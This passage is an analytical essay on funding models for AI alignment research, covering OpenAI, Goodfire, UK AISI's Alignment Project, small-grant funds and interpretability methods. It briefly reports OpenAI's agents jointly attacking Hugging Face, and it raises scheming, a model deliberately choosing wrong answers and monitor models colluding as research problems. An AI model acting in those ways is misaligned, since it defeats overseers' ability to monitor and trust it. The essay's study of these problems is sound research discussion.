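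The company promised this effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. But the team lasted only ten months. It published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained, which Goldman (2024) describes as folding the team into the company's broader research. According to Fortune (2024), eight more safety researchers, including another co-founder, John Schulman, had left by late August.

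Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

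The team therefore fairly clearly had too little computing power. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence, which it expected other teams to work on too. And the promise covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If that total had since tripled, for example, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been about 7 percent of the new total.

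The sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. One said the team had been short from the beginning. On either account, the team relied on one senior person to argue for its share, and nobody could replace him. A four-year promise gives a team little security if managers can revise it every quarter. Resolution's founders have less to fear from a change of management because their base grant doesn't depend on winning an internal argument every few months.

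After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories for making future ones safe. Since then it has found computing for safety when a current model caused trouble. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and introduced the additional monitoring. The 20 percent is computing used to monitor current models, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its earlier promise on research. But it suggests that OpenAI can find resources for an urgent failure that it could not find for a long-term problem.

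### Interpretability as a business

Goodfire pays for interpretability research with investors' money. In February 2026 it raised $150 million, almost as much as Resolution's whole grant, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its investors eventually need customers to pay for the research or a larger firm to buy the company.

AI companies might pay to compare two versions of a model and see what training changed, trace a fault to the data that caused it, or remove an unwanted behaviour directly. Banks and hospitals might pay for explanations of a model's decisions. Amodei points out that the law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, which rules out models that nobody can explain. He wants Anthropic to compete for this kind of business too.

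Scientific models are another market. Goodfire studied Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained on genetic data, and was able to recover a species' place on the tree of life from the numbers inside the model. Biologists already know much about how species are related, so they can check whether the interpretation is right. Researchers who study chatbots rarely have such a reliable answer to check against. Commercial work like this could therefore improve alignment researchers' methods, provided the methods also work on language models.

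Unlike AI companies, Goodfire has no chatbot of its own to defend when it studies other people's models, but it needs their permission to study private ones. Unlike a nonprofit, it has to find research that somebody will pay for. A tool that explains today's training runs has an obvious buyer, whereas a theory about deception in systems that may exist in 2032 does not. Goodfire would argue that a general science of neural networks serves both purposes, and it may be right, but its staff will probably spend more of their time on research that serves both. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked full-time on interpretability, so one well-funded start-up could noticeably change what the field studies.

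Goodfire is also hard to regard as a neutral judge because of its position at OpenAI and because Anthropic is one of its backers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to the start-up several times as their staff tried to understand the summer's security breaches. They explored a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Altman was particularly interested in research by Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI for Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

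Under the November agreement, Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and analyse models during training. They will publish some findings, but ITPro reports that their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This work is closer to consulting than to auditing, but it may still be the most useful thing Goodfire can do for safety, because the people who read its findings can change the training run. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, and Goodfire's case shows that these rules are necessary.

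### Too few bets, or the wrong systems

Companies have good reasons to favour experiments, though Resolution's founders complain that research has narrowed towards them. An experiment on a current model gives an answer quickly and may improve the product. The danger is that several companies could rely on the same false assumption and discover the mistake at the same time. The scheming experiment, for instance, depends on models writing down their reasoning honestly. If later models stop doing so, every method that relies on reading that reasoning could fail at once.

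Much of the evidence for narrowing comes from people with a stake in it, such as Irving, who competes with the companies for researchers. Altman and Brockman's statement is better evidence because they were describing their own plans, though it covers only OpenAI. Lists of publications would help, but companies may keep some work private, so a narrow list wouldn't prove that the research was narrow. The concentration of technical work around a few players doesn't prove it either, since one large company could in principle pursue many ideas.

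Anthropic's record partly answers the objection. Its founders made interpretability central to the company from the start, well before the research had any obvious use in a product. They soon got stuck because most of the neurons they examined responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. They kept going until they and others found the dictionary method behind the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. So a company can support a difficult idea for years when its leaders believe in it, but that support is vulnerable if those leaders lose their influence, as the Superalignment team's supporter in the leadership did.

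Defenders of company research reply that outsiders often study the wrong systems. The Hugging Face attack supports their argument, because it involved many agents working together inside a company. A university group with one small model would probably not have seen anything similar. Even the outsiders who investigated the attack struggled to understand it, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said he lacked good methods for working out what such groups of agents are trying to do.

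How much this matters depends on whether discoveries carry over from one model to another, and some interpretability discoveries do. Anthropic has used the dictionary method on models of all sizes, including some of the most advanced. The company found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion or more. He says outsiders can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, and he wants far more of them to do so.

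OpenAI concedes that companies have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research, and that today's dominant methods may not work as well on later systems as it hopes. In that case, it wants outsiders to have been working on ideas that don't depend on those methods. This is a good argument for funding both research that relies on the dominant methods and research that doesn't, but it gives a company little reason to do the latter itself.

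## The case for grant programmes with an agenda set by the funder

OpenAI has funded some outside work through the Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI launched in July 2025. Supporters of such programmes think a funder should do more than choose among the proposals it receives. Staff who understand the problem can divide it into parts, find researchers in other fields with the right skills, and stop funding work that isn't making progress. Without that guidance, a mathematician or economist who has never worked on alignment would need months to find out which questions matter.

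### Dividing the problem into parts

The institute's alignment team wrote the agenda and ran the programme. It worried that researchers left to themselves tend to pick problems that are elegant or easy to test, and neglect others that matter just as much. To counter this, AISI proposed starting from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and looking for the steps that nobody can yet support.

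The team drafted a safety case for a model trained by debate. A developer would have to show that training had taught the models to play the debate game well, that good play leads to correct answers, that the model behaves much the same once people are using it, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. Each claim raises several research problems. For the last claim, for instance, one wrong answer in a thousand may be tolerable if the errors are random, but a very capable model might be able to choose which answer to get wrong.

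In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described the rest of the plan, which was to fund as many attempts as possible at each subproblem. The team thought there were enough existing problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment, and that most of these problems could be solved independently.

A year later, when Pfau, Irving and their colleagues founded Resolution, they instead stressed the benefits of working in the same building. The two views are partly compatible. A complexity theorist can learn from a published agenda which theorem would help, but finding connections that nobody thought to write down probably takes regular conversation. If the later view is right, a programme with researchers spread across several countries loses more than the agenda implied.

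### Alignment for people who work on something else

The published agenda has a separate list of questions for each discipline. Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires, and they can restate Barnes's finding about debate in those terms. A dishonest debater can build a misleading argument with fairly little work, but the work the honest debater must do to refute it may roughly double with each added step, which would make it about a trillion times greater after 40 steps.

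A newer design, prover-estimator debate, is an attempt to get round this. One model breaks a claim into smaller claims, and a second model estimates how likely each is to be true. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm that needs the same kind of exponential amount of computation. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI's team says it suspects this is unavoidable and invites theorists to prove it or find a counterexample, work that doesn't require any opinion about superintelligence.

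Economists have long studied how to deal with a worker whom the employer can't fully observe. Carroll proved in 2015 that, under certain assumptions, an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do should pay the worker a fixed share of the output. One assumption is that the worker can't severely harm the employer, which would be reckless to assume about a very capable AI system. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* therefore includes the question of what arrangement would be best when reducing the chance of harm also makes the system less useful. Another question is about collusion. Developers may want one model to monitor another, but the two might be able to show each other parts of their code and so make promises that each has good reason to believe.

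Cognitive scientists can study the people who supervise AI systems. A person who audits a system's work may see almost nothing wrong for hours and then have to notice a rare, serious failure. AISI's *Cognitive Science* proposes experiments on how to keep such people attentive. It also suggests testing whether people judge a model's answers better after discussing them, and whether it helps to give more weight to the more confident judges.

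Some problems appear on more than one list. Cognitive scientists can measure which questions human judges tend to get wrong, and complexity theorists can look for a form of debate that stays reliable when judges are wrong about a small share of questions and nobody knows which. A commenter on the team's agenda doubted that anyone could isolate this problem, because nearly every error is systematic if human judgement is described in enough detail, and the subproblem then becomes as large as alignment itself. The team replied that its assumption about human error, though still a big one, at least suggests specific changes to the debate. The reply is fair, but the commenter had found a real weakness in the method. Some parts of alignment may not be cleanly separable, and a funder who divides the problem in the wrong place will get good answers that don't combine into a solution.

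### From a short form to monthly payments

Applications opened on 30 July 2025, and researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits anywhere in the world had six weeks to send an expression of interest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words for the problem, 500 for the timetable and expected output, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant earlier works and chose the part of the agenda that best fitted their proposal. Staff judged the forms on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical usefulness and the strength of the team.

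AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. It received more than 800 forms, which would total nearly a million words if all were full length, so it either made many of its decisions very quickly or announced the shortlist late.

Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to work on a full proposal with a research sponsor, an expert whom AISI assigned to help improve it. A sponsor might point out that somebody had already tried the idea, or that a more modest theorem would be more useful. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the proposals, which was sensible, since anyone who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to succeed. The other funders, which include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, could also score proposals by their own criteria, so AISI doesn't have complete control over what its programme funds.

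Successful applicants sign a standard agreement that AISI won't negotiate. According to AISI's *How to apply*, it then pays them monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. If a project collapses, the funder loses little more than its payments for the months already worked, whereas a donor who paid everything at the start would have to ask for money back. However, researchers must cover salaries while they wait to be paid, which is easy for a large university but may be hard for a nonprofit with two employees.

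To be paid, researchers have to report on their milestones, not necessarily reach them. That seems right, because an attempt at a proof can fail even when the work is good. But AISI's power to stop failing work is then of little use unless someone there can read the reports and tell whether a project that has fallen behind is unlucky or hopeless.

### Sixty projects from 800 applications

The 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or 7.5 percent of all applications and about 60 percent of those that reached the sponsor stage. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, for a total of £27 million.

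The programme had started with just over £15 million. Irving wrote that he and the team had found about 100 very promising applications and were £13 million to £17 million short of funding them all. New backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, then helped raise another £12 million. About 40 shortlisted projects still received no funding, some presumably because they looked weaker after a month's work.

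The presence of Bergemann and Morris among the grantees is better evidence for the position than the large number of applications, which mostly shows that researchers want grants. The economics agenda cites their earlier work as a promising source of ideas about what a strategic AI system would reveal or conceal, and about rules that hold up when the system has unexpected abilities. Both then applied, with colleagues, for funding to work on alignment. Part of their project examines how a developer can shape a system's behaviour by designing it to forget, which an employer can't do with people. It's hard to think of another alignment funder that would have got two such prominent theorists to work on this, although personal contact may have mattered as much as the published agenda.

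Experts who run a programme in a small field will often know the applicants. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, and his nonprofit LawZero received one of the grants. Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave few people qualified to advise, but the overlap makes it important to have strict rules about who judges which applications.

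### The second round

DSIT announced the grants on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which said a second round would open that summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave the same date. Irving launched Resolution with members of the alignment team in June. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

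Neither AISI's notice nor Resolution's launch post links the departures to the end of the second round. AISI's leadership was also changing. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that the institute had a new director, Henry de Zoete, and a new chief strategy officer. Jade Leung became vice-chair the following month, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The new leaders may have wanted different programmes, or the decision to end the round may predate them.

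A programme of this kind is easy to interrupt because the same small team wrote the agenda, reviewed the applications and advised the grantees throughout their projects. The £120 million that the Treasury has since promised the institute would pay for the first round more than four times over, but it can't quickly replace people who can judge whether a new idea in debate theory is any good. A conventional research council spreads its reviewing over hundreds of outside academics, so losing a few would hardly affect it, but those academics would probably never have written the agenda.

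An interruption in funding also does more damage to newcomers than to people already in the field. An economist who has spent a year learning about alignment will need another grant to continue, and may go back to studying auctions without one. Economists studying American biomedical research have found that it is expensive to draw established scientists into a new subject, so it is wasteful to lose them afterwards.

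AISI has some procedures that can continue without the people who left. AISI's *Grants* describes two earlier schemes. One funded 20 projects on the effects of AI on systems such as hospitals and power grids. The other, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. It already had research sponsors, usually for about two weeks, and paid grants monthly in arrears. Future programmes can reuse these procedures, provided the institute can find good sponsors.

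### Narrow calls and broad ones

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder that also backs the Alignment Project, took a much narrower approach in its Safeguarded AI programme. Like the American defence agency DARPA, ARIA gives a single programme director wide authority over a budget. The original plan for Safeguarded AI, announced in 2024 with £59 million, was to build an AI "gatekeeper". It would check another system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and approve only those it could prove were safe enough. A single design makes it clear how each team's work is useful to the others, but it also exposes all the teams to the same weaknesses. If nobody can build an accurate enough model of the world, most of the proofs will be of little use.

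Coefficient Giving issued a far broader request for proposals in 2025. It listed 21 research areas, offered about $40 million, and asked for only 300 words at the first stage. Researchers can learn little from such a long list about how their results would fit together. They mainly learn what the funder is willing to consider, which still helps them decide whether to apply.

Schmidt Sciences tends to write a separate call for proposals for each subject. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026), from a data institute at Ohio State University, lists two that closed in May 2026. One offered up to about $5 million, possibly more, for research on understanding and controlling the risks of the most capable models. The other offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research on ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. An applicant who wanted to study how a model does arithmetic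 would have had to explain how that work relates to deception.

The foundation's June 2026 call on interacting AI systems offered $10 million, enough for at least ten awards of the maximum size. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together that same summer, which showed that the funders had picked a real problem. University researchers had little reason to choose it on their own, since few of them could observe large groups of capable agents.

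### Do applicants bend their work to the call?

Applicants may say whatever the funder wants to hear. Universities employ people to help researchers find suitable calls. Ohio State has an internal database of more than 800 private funding opportunities, and the seminar that TDAI describes took its academics through the current ones, with sums and deadlines. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether people rejected from the institute's earlier schemes could resubmit the same application. Some applicants evidently had a project first and then looked for a call to fit it.

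Applicants often describe the same work in different words. This wastes time and may mislead the funder, but it does little to distort the research. Sometimes applicants do change direction, which is what the funder is paying for. The change is good if the funder's judgement is better than the researcher's.

As a precaution, AISI's alignment team welcomed projects that weren't on its lists, and suggested looking for ideas in the lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It also admitted that many of its questions were about debate because its own staff and collaborators had worked on debate, and warned applicants not to take this as a sign of importance. But relevance was the first criterion, and with a one in thirteen chance of funding, a cautious applicant would surely have picked a problem from AISI's lists.

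In the three projects that AISI chose to publicise, the researchers seem to be applying their existing expertise to a new problem rather than abandoning their interests. LawZero is building Bengio's own design, and the economists are applying the theory that made them well known. At Stanford, Silverstein had already developed the training method with a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca. The Stanford project is the hardest to judge. Besides trying to steer models towards aligned behaviour, the researchers will test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. If the link to alignment proves weak, the grant will have paid for better general training methods, which the companies would have been willing to fund themselves. An administrator without technical training could hardly assess that risk, so a funder needs expert staff, especially if it expects applicants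 to overstate their claims.

A mistaken agenda is more worrying than a few stretched applications, because a funder who chooses badly can waste dozens of projects at once, while a researcher wastes only one. If debate fails, theorems about exactly what resources prover-estimator debate requires will lose most of their value. Pfau expects many of the other subproblems to remain worth solving, because they would also arise with other ways of supervising strong models. The commenter who questioned the treatment of human error agreed, despite not expecting debate to work.

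The harm an agenda does also depends on who applies. A complexity theorist who has never thought about alignment has no plan of her own to give up, so a list of good questions can only help her. An alignment researcher with ten years' experience may know more than the people who wrote the call, and could do worse work by following it.

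## The case for letting researchers choose their own problems

Anyone who writes a research agenda has to judge which problems matter before seeing the results. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that no central authority can do this well. Some alignment researchers now make a similar argument about their own field.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

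Polanyi imagines a group of people who have to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they share out the pieces and work separately, hardly any pieces will fit together. If one person directs the others, the group can do no better than that person could alone. They work fastest when everyone can see the whole puzzle, because each piece someone fits shows the others what to try next. Scientists follow each other's progress by reading published results. Each scientist understands only a tiny part of science, but usually understands it better than a director would, so they should decide what to try there.

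He also thought it impossible to steer science towards useful ends. In January 1945 someone on a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded within months. The story shows how hard it is to foresee a theory's uses. It is weaker evidence against directing research, since the bomb came from a government project with a single goal.

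Polanyi's other main example is a 1945 British plan to have the Royal Society list neglected subjects for universities to take up. He helped compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. It recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester ever mentioned the recommendation to him. However, a list without funding was likely to have little effect, whereas UK AISI backed its own list with £27 million. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

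Polanyi wanted grants to go only to the people and subjects that scientists themselves consider most promising. No scientist can judge all of science, but each can judge work close to their own, and these overlapping judgements keep standards similar across fields. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but accepted this in order to keep out cranks. He wrote that where no sound scientific opinion exists, research stagnates and people build reputations on commonplace achievements. This makes his argument harder to apply to alignment, where researchers disagree about what counts as good work. He also accepted that scientists may willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency, and people who expect superintelligence within three years presumably consider the present an emergency.

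### When nobody agrees on the problem

Supporters of free choice argue that alignment research should not have a central agenda because researchers disagree about what the core problems are. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post by John Wentworth, observed that the lists of core problems Wentworth relied on all differed. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment theorist, had once published 27 disagreements with a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of these people must be at least partly wrong. If a large funder adopts one of the lists, everyone it funds will inherit that list's mistakes, whereas researchers who choose for themselves will probably make different mistakes from one another.

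The history of AI gives another reason to distrust expert opinion. Leo Gao, a participant in the same discussion, recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models. Almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they grow. A panel of respected academics in 2019 might well have funded something else. Still, the researchers who proved the academics wrong worked at a company that bet heavily on one idea, so the example supports funders who disagree with each other more than letting every researcher choose their own problems.

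### Why researchers may drift to easy problems

Wentworth himself is pessimistic about what researchers do with their freedom. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he compares most of them to the drunk in the old joke, who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He takes it as given that most of the field works on easy problems instead of those that might decide whether humanity survives, and he uses the post to explain why.

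Wentworth's main explanation for the crowding around easy problems is selection. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows, even when it could deceive the people checking. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. Bob works on debate, produces modest results, feels encouraged and wins more funding. A funder can easily see that Bob has results but not whether they matter. If this happens throughout the field, most of the people who stay will be working on easy problems. Wentworth accepts that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so the crowding alone doesn't prove that anyone has chosen badly.

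Wentworth also thinks people flinch from the hard part of a problem. A newcomer sees nowhere to start, turns back to something easier within seconds, and justifies the switch afterwards, perhaps by saying that the easier problem is a useful step or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth doesn't assess these justifications one by one, because he believes that people who lose one will quickly find another. This makes his claim very hard to test, since a researcher with good reasons for working on an easier problem would sound just like one who had flinched.

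Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says tend to see ways to approach the hard problems, and to give them a community mostly separate from the existing one. He blames the present situation on recruiting through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A reply giving MATS's perspective disputed this, reporting that only about 20 percent of participants in its previous four programmes were undergraduates and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. His account of recruitment therefore looks wrong for at least one of the field's main training programmes. MAISI's visiting professors will provide some evidence on whether his remedy works, although they are mathematicians rather than physicists.

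Gao objected that most work in every field is poor, and that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like a direct attempt to solve it. Wentworth answered that alignment is worse off because its most popular work is poor. But the two largely agreed about interpretability. Wentworth said that interpretability researchers would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if they had about ten times as much time as the world seems to have.

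Other participants defended working on tractable problems because researchers who do so find out when they are wrong, whereas theorists can spend years on elegant mathematics that turns out to have no bearing on real systems. One participant guessed that persisting with failing approaches had done as much damage as avoiding hard problems. Another thought Alice had given up too soon, because nobody has shown that her problem is unsolvable.

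The part about funding holds up best. One researcher wrote that short grants, which require visible progress, had kept them producing papers for longer than was sensible. This is only one person's experience, but it is the exact pressure that Wentworth's argument depends on. It doesn't settle what funders should do, however. UK AISI's alignment team had the same worry about easy problems and concluded that a funder should name the neglected ones. Supporters of free choice can reply that researchers who needed a new grant every six months were never really free to choose. The reply from MATS's side made a similar point and called for one or two years of unconditional funding for some newcomers.

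### How small grants work

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the best-known funder of people working alone. Manifund gives the fund's usual grant range as $5,000 to $200,000, for individuals, independent researchers and new projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Most of the fund's managers assessed applications part-time, alongside doing research or running organisations.

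For example, the fund gave early support to Wentworth's own research on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that different intelligent systems will tend to divide the world into the same concepts. If it is true, people may be able to find familiar concepts inside an AI system and use them to direct its goals. In the discussion of his post, one participant who is usually a critic of such theory thought that parts of the hypothesis seemed to hold for current models. Another thought it extremely unlikely that advanced systems would rely on these concepts enough for the plan to work. Years after the first grants, informed people still disagree about whether the research is succeeding.

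The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through a procedure called the S-Process. Twelve people made recommendations in 2025, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *Lightcone Commons* (2026), by Oliver Habryka, describes a new platform that uses the same method for several funders at once. Each evaluator ranks projects and states how much each project should receive before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can rank projects directly or rank the evaluators they trust. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets.

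Suppose one funder has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder also pays the last $50,000, which brings its share to about $83,000. Neither can veto the other's choices, so an unusual project needs only one enthusiastic backer with money. A committee that votes would probably reject it.

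Regranting to individuals is faster still. Manifund lets its regrantors decide independently, sometimes within days, and in 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million. Lightcone Commons also lets funders give chosen people a budget to spend immediately. If the next full round awards money to a project that one of them has funded, the first part of the award refills that person's budget. The immediate budget lets projects start months earlier, but the refill gives the person spending it a reason to prefer projects that the other evaluators will like.

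Training fellowships give newcomers less freedom, since fellows usually work with a mentor and may have to accept a project they don't consider useful. One critic in the discussion of Wentworth's post thought $30,000 a year would be better spent letting a newcomer think about the problem from scratch. Supporters of MATS replied that experienced mentors and critical colleagues are very valuable to people just starting out. Both could be right about different people, but a funder has to guess which approach would suit a particular newcomer.

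### Who has time to read the applications

Small grants take far more work per dollar than large ones. Resolution's $160 million would pay for more than 3,700 grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's average size. If each took ten hours to assess, an illustrative figure, one person would need about twenty years to assess them all. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, so it has good reason to make larger grants. It expects to keep rejecting good proposals so that it can concentrate on its biggest bets. According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving listed 226 public grants in 2025, slightly fewer than Manifund made, but gave away more than sixty times as much money.

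Part-time evaluators have even less time for each application. thezvi (2025), who has served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, describes its process as "highly time constrained" in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He worked well beyond the required hours but couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied on rules of thumb. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Astral Codex Ten's grant programme, which covers many causes, funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some great ideas partly because the evaluators couldn't examine them closely enough.

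Evaluators in a hurry will tend to back people they already know. thezvi sees this as a strength. He advises donors to look for good work that they understand and larger funders would overlook, and to give some people money without conditions. He disclosed that his own blog depends on such support. His advice could bring money to people no formal process would find, but only if they know a donor.

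The Long-Term Future Fund is closing because its managers had more valuable things to do, not because it lacked money, its head, Caleb Parikh, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026). Grants to individuals had also taken up a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. He thinks the field needs people who notice important ideas that others have missed more than it needs extra hours of evaluation. Noticing such ideas is harder for full-time grantmakers because they lose touch with research. If he is right, hiring more staff will solve only part of the problem, because the people best able to judge unusual research are usually busy doing their own.

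The fund is spending about $2.8 million of its remaining money on existing applications and similar projects, and giving about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has full-time staff, accepts applications at any time and will typically make grants of less than $150,000. Its founders expect many of their best grants to go to projects they would never have thought to request. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too.

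### Working alone

Freedom to choose problems matters much less to a researcher who can't afford to work on most of them. A $40,000 grant might support one person for part of a year, with little left for computing. That is enough for some theory and for interpretability research on small models, but not for experiments on large models or for the security a company might demand before sharing an unreleased one.

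Isolation can be just as damaging. One participant in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* had spent months at a time on the hardest version of the problem, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. Another cited Darwin and Einstein as scientists who worked for years without publishable results on their main question, but a third pointed out that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500. Polanyi thought a scientist needed "a secluded place among like-minded colleagues", and the helpers in his puzzle are only useful because they can see what the others are doing. His argument therefore supports university departments more than researchers working by themselves.

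Alignment researchers also see less of each other's work than Polanyi's helpers do, because researchers rarely write up their failures. Several participants wanted them to publish more of these failures. If five people have separately tried an idea and given up without publishing, a sixth who is free to choose may well pick it too and waste another year.

### Does free choice produce variety?

Free choice produces variety only if people start from different ideas. Many newcomers to alignment read the same websites and take the same introductory courses. One critic of Wentworth's post complained that BlueDot's course had dropped its module on agent foundations, and that three-fifths of the articles in a shorter version were about reinforcement learning from human feedback and a closely related method. Another participant thought too many junior researchers had gone into interpretability, though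 no funder had told them to. A grant programme that accepts any topic will mostly receive applications on topics that applicants already know about.

The available spending figures don't show whether technical researchers are trying different approaches. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that AI work received 86 percent of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to 89 organisations, but that figure covers everything from technical research to advocacy.

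Who evaluates applications probably matters as much as how freely applicants can choose their problems. Habryka's first seven confirmed evaluators for *Lightcone Commons* included Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (both of MIRI), Parikh, thezvi and Habryka himself. They disagree about many things, but several have argued with each other on LessWrong for years and have similar ideas about what the hard problems are. They may well back theorists whom a company or government would ignore, but an economist or biologist with an unfamiliar approach might have a better chance with UK AISI, whose agenda at least has a section addressed to economists.

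## Should interpretability research have to prove useful now?

Some interpretability researchers already have considerable freedom to choose their problems, and they disagree about how to use it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its work by whether it helped with specific safety problems. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on more researchers to do the same. The team denied that it had to prove useful to Google, and pointed out that people outside the companies had made similar arguments. If the team's account is right, the dispute that followed is about how to do good research, and it gives some idea of how requiring near-term usefulness would affect the field.

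### Taking a network apart

Researchers had hoped to explain a network completely, as an engineer might learn how a machine works by taking it apart. Supporters call this ambitious interpretability. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains the approach in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A feature is a property of the input that part of the network responds to, such as a car, a curve or a floppy ear. Weights are the numbers that connect features, and a circuit is a group of connected features that does a job together. For example, features for wheels and windows might feed into one for cars. Olah's team found curve detectors in every image-recognition network it examined, which suggested that lessons from one network would apply to others.

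Language models turned out to be harder to interpret because they use overlapping patterns to represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers call this superposition. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated it as the problem to solve before the rest of the programme could go ahead.

The dictionary method behind the Golden Gate Bridge experiment was an attempt to separate the overlapping patterns. The network that learns the dictionary, a sparse autoencoder, approximates the list of numbers x at one point in a model as a sum:

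x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern from the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the text. Training minimises the approximation error but also penalises large values of f, so nearly all of them are zero for any given text. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active patterns for people to read but makes the approximation worse. If the method had worked perfectly, researchers could have translated any internal state of a model into a short list of concepts.

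### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with less error for the same number of active patterns. It later decided that this had taught it very little. If a new design cut the error from 20 to 15 percent, nobody could say how small the error had to be before the dictionary would help catch a lying model, or whether the remaining 15 percent contained the lie. The error was clearly not just noise, because larger dictionaries picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in it.

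The team learned more from testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It expected a classifier built from a few readable patterns to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary classifier trained on the same internal numbers, but found that it generally did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. Another group, however, found them better for detecting personal information, except when the data was only in English.

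Researchers also disagree about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal numbers or removing one. The paper AxBench found that simple methods steered models better than sparse autoencoders, but a later reply argued that sparse autoencoders can win. Both are mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page of rap lyrics about the field.

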